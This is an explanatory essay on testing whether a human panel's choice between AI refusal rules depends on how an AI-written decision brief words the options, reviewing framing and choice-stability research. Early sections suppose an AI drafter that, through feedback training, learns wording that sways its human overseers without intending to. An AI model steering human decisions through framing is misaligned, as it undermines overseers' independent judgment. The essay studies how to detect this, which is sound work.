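# Testing whether people's value judgments depend on how an AI words the decision

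## What it means for a choice not to depend on wording

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. Psychologists have studied the effect since the early 1980s, mostly with short written problems about lives, money or medical treatment. It now matters for AI systems too, because they draft documents that people read before making a decision. Any drafter has to choose some wording, and if that wording changes the reader's choice, the drafter has made part of the decision.

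Suppose an AI system doing alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend, is working on a medical assistant. It has two candidate refusal rules, which determine when the assistant declines to answer. Rule A is stricter than Rule B, so it stops more dangerous requests but also turns away some patients and nurses with legitimate questions. Choosing between the rules is a normative choice, one that depends on values as well as facts, because no experiment can settle how many unanswered patients are worth one prevented overdose. The system therefore writes a decision brief, which presents the facts, the options and the arguments for each, and asks a human panel to choose. In one version of the brief, Rule A "answers 900 of 1,000 legitimate requests". In the other, it "refuses 100 of 1,000 legitimate requests". The two versions are otherwise identical, including the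 harm figures for Rule B.

Developers have reasons to leave such choices to people. One is that excess caution is not a safe default. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, treats it as just as real a risk as harm. Another is that a company has no special authority over the trade-off. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to sensitive prompts. A reasoning model then looked for places where their rankings departed from OpenAI's written rules and proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI conceded that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback.

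*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches a similar division of labor for the early stage of automated alignment research. AI agents run the experiments, while humans set the targets and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. But the agents also make many small decisions, including how to present results, and those decisions influence the larger human judgments. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human feedback pushes AI output toward whatever looks right to human judges. A system could learn persuasive wording that way without intending to persuade.

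If 60% of the panel would choose Rule A after reading "answers 900" but only 45% would after reading "refuses 100", the drafter's phrasing decides whether Rule A wins a majority. An honesty rule doesn't fix this. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to avoid deceptive framing and selective emphasis, but both sentences about Rule A are true, and a reader can work out either from the other.

### The disease problem

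In a classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). The students read that a disease threatened to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A. Another 155 students read about the same programs, described by deaths instead of lives saved: under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose Program C, which has the same outcome as Program A.

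If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so Programs A and C are arithmetically the same. Researchers dispute whether readers take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A square root roughly approximates that curve. When outcomes are counted as lives saved, the certain 200 is worth √200 (about 14.1) and the gamble is worth a third of √600 (about 8.2), so the certain option looks better. When they are counted as deaths, the certain 400 is a loss of √400 (20) and the gamble is a loss of two-thirds of √600 (about 16.3), so the gamble looks better. The wording sets the reference point (everyone dead, or everyone alive),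 and the curvature produces the reversal. The full theory also makes losses steeper than gains and distorts probabilities, but neither feature is necessary to explain the reversal.

Some of the 50-point difference may reflect indifference rather than inconsistency. Both programs save 200 people on average, and Kühberger (2023) notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that the students had no way to answer that they were indifferent. Someone with no preference doesn't contradict herself by picking the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other. But if the wording leads most of a panel's indifferent members to pick the same option, it still determines which rule the panel chooses.

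A preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them, a principle Kühberger calls description invariance. A person shows frame invariance when she makes the same choice under every equivalent frame. A frame is a feature of presentation, such as wording or order, that does not affect which option is better.

### Which changes count

Equivalent frames are versions of a brief that state the same facts and options in different words or a different order. Emphasis frames select or stress different considerations, so their content differs too. Kühberger gives the example of government aid to the poor, which can be presented as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. A reader who responds differently to the two may have good reasons, because each includes something the other leaves out. So it is fair to demand frame invariance only when the frames are equivalent.

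Much of the research on framing therefore can't answer the question about the panel. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman cite a count of 372 political framing experiments, of which only 10% used equivalent frames.

The refusal-rule brief allows at least three equivalent changes. The last row of the table is there for contrast.

| Change | What the panel reads | What stays fixed |
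|---|---|---|
| Starting text | "Rule A answers 900 of 1,000 legitimate requests." | |
| Paraphrase | "Out of 1,000 legitimate requests, Rule A answers 900." | Numbers, order of the rules, positive wording |
| Reorder | The same sentences, with Rule B before Rule A | Every sentence |
| Reframe | "Rule A refuses 100 of 1,000 legitimate requests." | Facts, order of the rules |
| Emphasis | The starting text plus a story about a nurse who could not get a dosage in time | Not equivalent, since the story adds content |

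A paraphrase meant as a mild comparison should keep the original numbers and units, because changing the unit reframes the choice. Sahn and colleagues mention an experiment in which an education initiative drew more support at $250 a month than at $3,000 a year, although the amounts are equal.

The reframing in the table also describes one property of an option by its good or its bad side, which psychologists call attribute framing (the stock example is ground beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat). The disease problem is different because it offers a choice between a certainty and a gamble, which the panel doesn't face. Kühberger's impression is that attribute framing effects are robust, but he knows of no meta-analysis that gives their overall size. The 50-point difference in the disease problem therefore can't be used to predict the size of the effect for Rule A.

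Sahn and colleagues studied a situation closer to the panel's. They gave a representative sample of American adults real figures about school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospitals, stated as either the share of good outcomes or the share of bad ones. People who read the negative version were angrier and more worried, and they rated the problem as more serious and more deserving of government attention. Other participants judged policies described as either increasing the good outcomes or reducing the bad ones, and the wording had no detectable effect on their support.

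The refusal-rule brief falls between those two results. Its sentence about Rule A reports how something performs, like the problem descriptions that moved people, but the panel then has to choose a rule, which is more like judging a policy. Predicting a sizable effect and predicting none are both defensible, which is a good reason to run the test.

### Measuring the difference

The net shift is the share of people choosing an option under one frame minus the share choosing it under the other. With the invented figures above, Rule A gets 60% under "answers" and 45% under "refuses", a net shift of 15 points. In the disease problem, the net shift toward the certain option was 50 points. Showing each frame to a separate group is enough to measure it.

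The flip rate is the share of people whose own choice differs between two presentations, so each person has to answer twice. Say 100 people read both versions of the brief. Twenty choose Rule A under "answers" and Rule B under "refuses", and five do the opposite. The flip rate is 25%, while the net shift is 20 minus 5, again 15 points. Because flips in opposite directions cancel in the net shift, it can be zero even when many people change their choice.

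The two disease groups contained different students, so their answers only put limits on the flip rate. If the groups were alike, between 50% and 94% of people would have switched between wordings. The upper limit adds the 72% who could have left the certain option to the 22% who could have moved toward it. A flip rate also includes inconsistency unrelated to wording, because some people change their answer when they read exactly the same brief again. The flip rate for identical briefs is the repeat baseline, and a flip rate across frames is hard to interpret without it.

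A remedy is anything meant to make the panel's choice depend less on the wording, such as printing both figures ("answers 900 and refuses 100"). The remedy effect is the net shift without the remedy minus the net shift with it. If printing both figures cut the net shift from 15 points to 5, the remedy effect would be 10 points. Detecting a change that small takes a large panel.

This subtraction can mislead. If a remedy overcorrected, so that Rule A did 15 points *worse* under "answers", the remedy effect would be 30 points even though the panel was just as dependent on wording as before. Any report of a remedy effect should therefore give both net shifts next to it.

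### The panel's sensitivity and the model's

The wording of a researcher's prompt can also affect what the AI system writes. If the prompt asks how many legitimate requests are refused under Rule A, the system may well write a brief about refusals. Researchers have published many experiments on how AI models respond to the wording of their prompts, partly because such experiments are cheap to run. The results are easy to mistake for evidence about people.

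In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models problems built like the disease problem. When the models had only the problem to read, they chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. All six were older models that answered without a reasoning step. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the frame affected conversational models but not reasoning models. The large gaps may therefore be weak evidence about current systems that reason before answering.

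Chandramouli and Gernand's study also shows why tests on people should present each topic with both gain and loss wording. In the original four scenarios, the disease outbreak and the reserve fund always had gain wording, while the storm and the wildfire always had loss wording, so a difference between gains and losses could just be a difference between topics. For the models, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of every scenario, so that each topic appeared both ways. The 198 students saw only the originals, with the gains first. When they had read little or no extra information, their choices differed by 19 points between the gain and loss scenarios, but the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and order.

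In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the models gave different verdicts on unchanged posts 4–13% of the time. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The layout of the task mattered most. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time across structured layouts that moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict.

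According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people to such changes in wording. The answer hardly matters for the panel, because a model that reaches the same verdict under every prompt can still write a brief whose wording sways readers, and a model whose verdict changes can write one that doesn't. The only way to find out whether people's choices depend on the brief is to observe those choices.

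### Consistent and wrong

Even if the panel picks Rule A by the same margin under every wording, it could still be making a mistake. The members might all have misread the harm figures, or share a blind spot about the patients Rule A turns away.

Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to a view of mountains. If the relative height of two peaks appears to change as a traveler moves, at least one impression was wrong, even if the traveler never learns the true heights. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to moral judgment in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. When equivalent descriptions produce judgments that can't both be correct, at least one is wrong, though we may not know which. However, a judgment that stays the same across wordings isn't necessarily correct.

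Sometimes comparing the frames reveals the better answer. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students made two choices about money, one between gains and one between losses, and 73% picked the same pair of options. Another group saw the pairs with their outcomes added up. The popular pair offered a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760, while another pair offered the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. All 86 students in that group chose the second pair. Comparing the frames doesn't settle the disease problem, and Tversky and Kahneman say it isn't obvious which preference to abandon. They also claim that people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame. This is plausible, and it is the main reason to care about invariance, but they don't test it.

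AI models can become more consistent without judging better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after. Its tendency to side with whoever told the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

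A remedy for human panels could go wrong in the same way. If both briefs began with "experts recommend Rule A", the net shift might well fall close to zero because most of the panel would follow the recommendation.

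## Moral questions in two wordings: separate groups or the same people twice

Someone testing the refusal-rule brief can give each wording to a separate group, or give both wordings to the same people at different times. Most of what psychologists know about moral framing comes from experiments with separate groups. McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles on the subject, covering 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Of these articles, 86 used separate groups, 19 showed the same people both versions, and four had a design that McDonald and colleagues could not establish.

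The pool included only experiments that posed a moral question in two ways, once in terms of its good outcomes and once in terms of its bad ones, with the same expected result in both. The decision also had to be about someone else, so a choice about another person's surgery qualified but a choice about one's own did not. The panel's choice meets this second condition because it affects patients the panel will never meet.

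### The pooled effect

With separate groups, the pooled effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a d of 0.50 is a net shift of about 20 percentage points. By the same conversion, the 50-point difference in the original disease problem, the best-known framing experiment, is a d of at least 1.2, more than twice the average.

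The average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and small experiments with small effects are scarce in this literature. McDonald and colleagues also found a cluster of results right at the threshold of statistical significance. They suspect that journals favored significant results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance.

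To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary results until the small studies spread evenly around the average. After 93 additions, d fell to 0.22, a net shift of 9 or 10 points. The correction assumes that the lopsidedness comes from unpublished studies. Small experiments can also produce bigger effects for other reasons, such as starker wording, so the true average could lie on either side of 0.22, though it seems very unlikely to be zero. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing research still looks solid, while research on priming, the study of how barely noticeable cues steer people's judgments, has had a series of dramatic replication failures.

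It is less clear how far the average applies to a refusal rule. Of the 243 effects from separate groups, 207 (85%) came from the disease problem itself (116) or from variants with a different number of lives or another catastrophe (91). In most of these problems, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. McDonald and colleagues couldn't tell whether the effect depends on that feature, because too few experiments lacked it.

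Within those limits, the effect was fairly consistent. It was 0.51 when lives were at stake and 0.43 when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. It was about the same size for students and other adults, and for people tested online and in person.

For experiments that showed both versions to the same people, the pooled d was 0.67. McDonald and colleagues warn that this d has a different denominator from the one for separate groups, so a larger value does not necessarily mean that framing is stronger in this design. With separate groups, the denominator is the standard deviation of people's answers, σ, while with the same people it is the standard deviation of each person's *change* between versions. The latter equals σ√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. People who lean toward an option in one version usually lean toward it in the other,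 so r tends to be high and the denominator small. At r = 0.72, the same shift in answers gives a d of 0.50 with the first denominator and 0.67 with the second.

### Are 80% of people unaffected?

Neither figure shows how many people's judgments depend on the wording. Demaree-Cotton (2014) tried to supply that number in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. She argues that the mere existence of framing effects doesn't establish this, and that he would also have to show that a frame is *likely* to determine what a person believes.

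She subtracts one group's percentage from the other's. If 90% of one group call an action right and 20% of the other group do, she infers that 70 of every 100 people would have given the opposite verdict under the other frame and 30 would have given the same one.

One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When participants read the version with a stranger first and the one with a friend last, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. She concludes that order determined 22% of these judgments and did not affect the other 78%. Across about 30 such effects, the unaffected share averages 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is enough to make a belief unjustified, and the remaining 20% is well below that.

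McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reject the inference. They argue that a difference between two groups isn't the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame, and that it doesn't show how much people vary in their susceptibility to framing.

They are right about this, and Demaree-Cotton's own table illustrates it. In one comparison, 38% of respondents agreed with a principle about punishment in each of the two orders. She leaves such null results out of her average and suggests imagining them as close to 100% unaffected. But the people who agreed in one order might not have agreed in the other. The share of respondents who would have switched could be anywhere from 0% to 76%, with equal numbers switching in each direction.

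Her 80% is an upper limit on the share of people unaffected by the frame. It equals that share only if the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. She states this assumption in an aside, where she says that people who answer against the pull of a frame have no chance of switching.

The meta-analysis doesn't replace Demaree-Cotton's figure, because it mostly covers different frames. Nearly all of her comparisons change the order in which people read the cases, and four replace "you" with a named stranger. She excluded the disease problem because it has people choose the program they favor rather than judge what is morally right.

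Demaree-Cotton also acknowledges that her 20% rate is ambiguous. It could mean that everyone's judgment follows the frame one time in five, or that a fifth of people follow it every time. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. The difference matters for a panel because choosing different members would help in the second case.

Framing effects can also add up. If three features of a brief each had an independent 20% chance of determining a reader's choice, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiment on how frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2021. Demaree-Cotton expects judgments about ordinary moral questions to be less susceptible to framing than judgments about the dilemmas psychologists use, because framing effects in other fields shrink when people hold strong attitudes. That is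 plausible for lying or torture, but few panelists will have strong attitudes about how often a medical assistant should decline to answer.

### What two groups can reveal

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, examine what can be concluded from a pair of group percentages, and under which assumptions. In their hypothetical example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers share their data under an opt-in policy, which requires their permission, and 65% do under an opt-out policy, which lets the company use the data unless customers object.

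Each customer has two potential choices. Y(0) is her choice under opt-in and Y(1) is her choice under opt-out, where 1 means sharing and 0 means refusing. The company learns only one of the two, because each customer faces only one policy. She is consistent if Y(0) and Y(1) are equal.

Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The policy is a genuine frame, so it doesn't alter what the customer wants. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect.
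- The company assigns customers to policies at random, or in some other way that has nothing to do with how they would choose.
- A customer who would choose the same thing under both policies prefers what she chooses. Goldin and Reck call this the consistency principle.
- Opt-out may turn a refuser into a sharer, but never the reverse, so Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for everybody. This is frame monotonicity.

If all four hold, anyone who shares under opt-in would also share under opt-out, so 40% of customers always share. Anyone who refuses under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in, so 35% never share. The other 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who are consistent, 53% (0.40/0.75) prefer sharing.

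Without monotonicity, some customers may dislike being steered and share only when sharing is *not* the default. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. If a fraction x of customers are frame-defiers, they are among both the 40% who share under opt-in and the 35% who refuse under opt-out, so the groups that always share and always refuse are each smaller by x than they seemed. The group that follows the default must then be larger by x to keep the totals at 40% and 65%. The flip rate is therefore 25% + 2x. Since x can't exceed 35%, the flip rate could be anything from 25% to 95%.

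| | No defiers | 10% defiers | 35% defiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under both policies | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Refuse under both policies | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| Share only under opt-out | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| Share only under opt-in | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| Flip rate | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer sharing | 53% | 55% | 100% |

The last row of the table is more robust to defiers than the flip rate. The simple formula counts half the defiers as consistent sharers and half as consistent refusers, which pulls its answer toward 50%. The true figure is therefore at least 53%, so a majority of consistent customers prefer sharing whether or not there are defiers.

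The preferences of the inconsistent customers are harder to infer. Under monotonicity, between 40% and 65% of *all* customers prefer sharing. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The company also can't assume that inconsistent customers want the same thing as consistent ones. Goldin and Reck also analyzed enrollment in an employer's pension plan and found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were more inclined to prefer enrolling.

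The same reasoning applies to the panel's invented figures, 60% for Rule A under "answers 900" and 45% under "refuses 100". If monotonicity holds, 45% would choose Rule A under either wording, 40% would choose Rule B under either, and 15% follow the wording, so 53% of the consistent members support Rule A. But defiers are easy to imagine here. A reader who takes "answers 900" as a sales pitch might turn against Rule A, and one who worries mainly about overdoses might be reassured by "refuses". With enough defiers, the flip rate could again be as high as 95%.

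Goldin and Reck's framework also shows a problem with correcting for wording by giving half the panel each version and adding up the votes. Members who follow the wording split evenly, which pulls the result toward 50%. Suppose 56% of members would always choose Rule A, 24% would always choose Rule B and 20% follow the wording. Rule A gets 66% of the combined vote, so it fails if the panel requires two-thirds, although 70% of the consistent members want it.

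### Asking the same people twice

To find out whether anyone defies the frame, researchers have to ask the same people twice.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups isn't enough to estimate accurately how much framing affects moral judgment. They tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same participants both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

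They also write that all earlier work on moral framing had used separate groups. This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis that Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote in the same year, which includes 19 articles that tested the same people on both wordings. Perhaps, like Demaree-Cotton, they don't count answers to the disease problem as moral judgments.

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and new names for the programs. Seventy-two percent made the same choice both times, about 21% switched in the direction expected from the framing, and about 7% switched in the opposite direction.

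The same students also voted twice in an imaginary election, about 25 minutes apart. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but a different candidate stood for the status quo in each version. LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that this changes slightly more than the description. This time 38% changed their vote, about 22% with the frame and 16% against it, for a net shift of only about 5 points.

Some people who went against the frame may not have been defiers. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented the same dilemmas twice, about a week apart and in the same wording, and 14% of judgments switched sides. Without a similar repeat test for the disease problem and the election, nobody can tell defiers from people who were undecided.

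### The second answer depends on the first

LeBoeuf and Shafir randomized which version came first, so the first answers alone form an ordinary experiment with separate groups. In those answers, 25% of students who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read about lives lost, a net shift of 32 points. Across both answers from every student, the net shift is 14 points.

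The smaller figure, 14, is the average of the shift in the first answers, which was 32, and the shift in the second answers, which must therefore be about −4. So the wording of the second version made almost no difference to how the two groups compared. The flip rate of 28% is slightly below the minimum of 32% that the first answers imply, though a gap that small could be chance.

Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave both versions to 89 students at Wichita State University, with similar results. On first reading, 76% chose the certain option when the problem described lives saved, and 27% did when it described deaths. The paper's counts imply that on second reading the figures were 48% and 40%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 49 points to 8.

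Reading the second version changed some students' answers. Among those who read about lives saved first, the share fell from 76% to 40% when they went on to read about deaths. Among those who read about deaths first, it rose from 27% to 48%. Each group's second answers were closer to its first than they would have been if the students hadn't read the other version beforehand. Experimenters call this carry-over, and it makes a person's second answer a poor guide to what they would have chosen if they had read only that version.

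The usual explanation for weaker effects in this design is that participants see what the experiment is about and make their answers match. To check how often people do see it, Lambdin and Shaffer showed 72 psychology students both versions of three classic experiments and asked them to state the researchers' hypothesis. Even with lenient marking, only 32% stated it correctly for the disease problem, 7% for a child custody case and 3% for a choice between lotteries. One student who rated the design as completely transparent thought the topic was how many people would die under each program. Putting the two versions on the same page or on separate pages made no significant difference, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 20 points or more.

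Researchers often try to hide the connection between the two versions with filler questions or a delay. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs*, tested these disguises in three experiments on attribute framing and choices between a certainty and a gamble. They could measure framing effects without any disguise, and found no convincing evidence that disguises are worth the effort. They also suggest that the two versions may not be the same task. If so, different answers needn't be inconsistent.

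These results suggest that the design is more usable than its critics suppose, since researchers can show people both versions and still detect a framing effect. But the effect can be much smaller than it was on first reading, as it was for Lambdin and Shaffer's own students. It may shrink simply because people remember what they chose, even if they don't guess the hypothesis.

Carry-over is a more serious problem for anyone testing a remedy. LeBoeuf and Shafir also had their students fill in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of the high scorers chose consistently, compared with 65% of the low scorers. But the frame affected high and low scorers equally on the first version they read, so this gap doesn't show that thoughtful people resist framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir attribute it to thoughtful students being better at recognizing the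 problem the second time and so keeping to their earlier choice, which the first frame had already influenced.

A remedy could lower the panel's flip rate without making its decisions depend less on wording. Suppose the brief urged members to think carefully, and this made them better at remembering and repeating their first decision. The flip rate would fall, but a panel that read only one brief would be as affected by its wording as before.

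A longer gap between readings might reduce carry-over, but the evidence is mixed. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite an experiment with a week between versions, in which how much people enjoyed thinking no longer predicted how consistent they were. But in a conference poster by Lawson (2021), reflective and numerate people were more consistent even when they saw the versions on different days, though the results varied somewhat from problem to problem.

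The long gap does at least work in practice. Landy (2023) had 134 undergraduates judge moral dilemmas in two sessions about two weeks apart, and reproduced a large difference from earlier studies (d = 0.81). That experiment changed how the students answered but not how the dilemmas were worded, which is a good reason to keep the answer format identical when testing a brief. But a long gap also gives people more time to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the brief.

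The real panel will read only one brief, once, so the best estimate of how far the wording moves its decision comes from first answers, with members assigned to a wording at random. Any remedy should also be shown to work on first answers. The same members can then read the other version a week or two later. Their second answers show how many people change their answer and in which direction, as long as some members get an identical brief both times for comparison. The two sets of answers should be reported separately, because combining them would have hidden more than half of the effect in LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem.

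## Kidney allocation choices repeated: how often people change without any reframing

Some people who change their answer when a question is reworded would have changed it anyway. A researcher can find out how many by asking the question again with the same wording. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* with a plainly normative choice. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney.

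Participants read eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of child dependents, the time on the waiting list and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the results cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

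People changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed least often when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and more often when the facts were evenly divided.

Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and which patient appeared on the left each time they repeated a pair, so that people wouldn't recognize it. A new order is itself an equivalent frame, so some of the changed choices could be order effects. A strict repeat baseline would keep the order fixed.

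### From departures to flips

Keswani and colleagues give each person a response stability score for each repeated pair:

RS = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the pair)

Someone who picks Patient A in 8 of 10 presentations scores 0.8 under the paper's formula. The paper's text describes the score instead as the share of answers that deviate from the more frequent one, which would be 0.2. The formula must be correct, because the paper also gives the score a range of 0.5 to 1. The 6–20% figure seems to be 1 minus this score.

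A flip rate, which compares two of a person's answers with each other, can be higher than the rate at which she departs from her usual answer. If a person chose Patient A 8 times out of 10, 20% of her answers depart from her usual choice. Her ten answers form 45 possible pairs, and 16 of those (8 × 2) contain one answer of each kind, so two of her answers picked at random differ about 36% of the time.

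If each person has a stable preference, and each answer departs from it with probability *e*, independently of the others, then two answers differ when exactly one of them departs. Either answer can be the one that departs, with probability *e*(1 − *e*) in each case, so the flip rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*). If *e* is 0.10, the flip rate is 18%. It is slightly below 20% because the answers match when both depart.

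By this formula, departure rates of 6–20% correspond to flip rates of about 11–32%. The true flip rates could be lower, because some people depart more often than others. If half the participants never depart and the other half do so 20% of the time, the average departure rate is 10%, but the flip rate is 16% instead of the 18% the formula gives.

The score also makes people look more consistent than they are. A person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often, and even random answers usually favor one option over a short run. Someone who tossed a coin for all six presentations in three sessions would score 0.66 on average, not 0.50. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this bias, because a coin tosser's two answers differ half the time on average, regardless of the number of presentations.

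### How much change to expect

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, used more sessions and far fewer people. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

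In one contested case from the larger experiment, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterward. People chose Patient A 53% of the time. Across the three contested cases, people gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time, compared with more than 99% in three easy cases. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person to the same contested case would differ about 20% of the time.

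Careless clicking explains little of this. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let people go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. In the contested cases, they also spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were less stable when the decision was close, judging by the weight each person seemed to give each fact.

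Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a somewhat lower rate, 14%, for moral dilemmas repeated a week apart. That is an average over six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. The rates ranged from 8% for a dilemma about harvesting organs to 20% for the least stable one. Participants could also answer "neither", and another 11% of judgments moved to or from that answer. Members of a panel that has to pick a rule would probably switch more often, because those who are undecided can't answer "neither".

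Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also report a correlation of 0.66 between first and second ratings. Psychologists often use such correlations to judge whether a questionnaire is reliable, but a correlation can't serve as a baseline for how often people change sides when the question is simply repeated. If everyone's rating rose by two points on the seven-point scale, the correlation would be perfect even though many people had switched sides.

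Two other studies measured how often people change their choices when the options involve money gambles. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had people choose between the same pairs of gambles at least four times. Hollard et al. (2016), in *Consistent inconsistencies?*, repeated choices between a sure amount and a gamble.

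| Study | Choice | Time between answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Moral dilemmas | 6–8 days | 14% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Contested kidney cases | Minutes to two weeks | About 20% (calculated) |
| Spicer and colleagues | Pairs of gambles | Minutes to a week | 19% and 24% (two experiments) |
| Hollard et al. | Sure amount or gamble | Minutes | 30% |

The figure in the last row is probably high because the sure amount always equaled the gamble's average payout and participants had five seconds to answer. Two defensible refusal rules are also closely matched, but the panel will have more time to choose between them. For planning, 15–20% seems a sensible guess for the share of answers that will change when the same question is repeated, though anyone running the test should measure this with the actual brief.

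### Random variation or a changed rule

A person can give different answers because she weighs the facts the same way and wavers on close calls, or because she has begun to weigh them differently. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much each fact counted. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the share of matching predictions, corrected for matches that would occur by chance:

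(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.6.

Model stability declined as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but constant random variation would not produce this decline, because two models would disagree as much after two days as after eight.

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on both measures. The 196 with steadier answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the most important one, so they appear to have simplified their rule. Another 55 changed their answers often while the models fitted to their choices stayed about the same, as would happen if they were applying a fixed but complicated rule and sometimes wavered.

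The remaining 153 people were inconsistent on both measures. They used the most facts, and the weights they gave those facts changed from session to session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may be treating each case afresh or answering partly at random. It is hard to tell which, because erratic answers alone can make the fitted weights vary. The strong correlation (0.74) between session number and change in the weights doesn't settle the question, because the change is measured as a running total, which can't fall.

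There is better evidence that something in this group drifted over time. Keswani and colleagues trained a model to predict people's choices from one session's answers, and it made errors more often as people answered more questions after that session. This held for three of the four sessions they trained on. Random variation causes prediction errors, but they would become more frequent only if the variation itself increased, perhaps because people tire.

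Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions. These models agreed 80% of the time, only slightly more than the models of two different people (73%). As a control, they fitted models in the same way to the choices of a simulated decider who applied one fixed rule without error. Those models agreed 89% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement between any two fitted models comes from limited data.

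Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 89% for their simulated decider and 80% for people as evidence that people change their rules. But the simulated decider, unlike people, applies its fixed weights without random error. Adding a realistic amount of random error would lower its figure below 89%, possibly as far as 80%. Without that second simulation, we can't tell whether the gap reflects a changed rule or noise.

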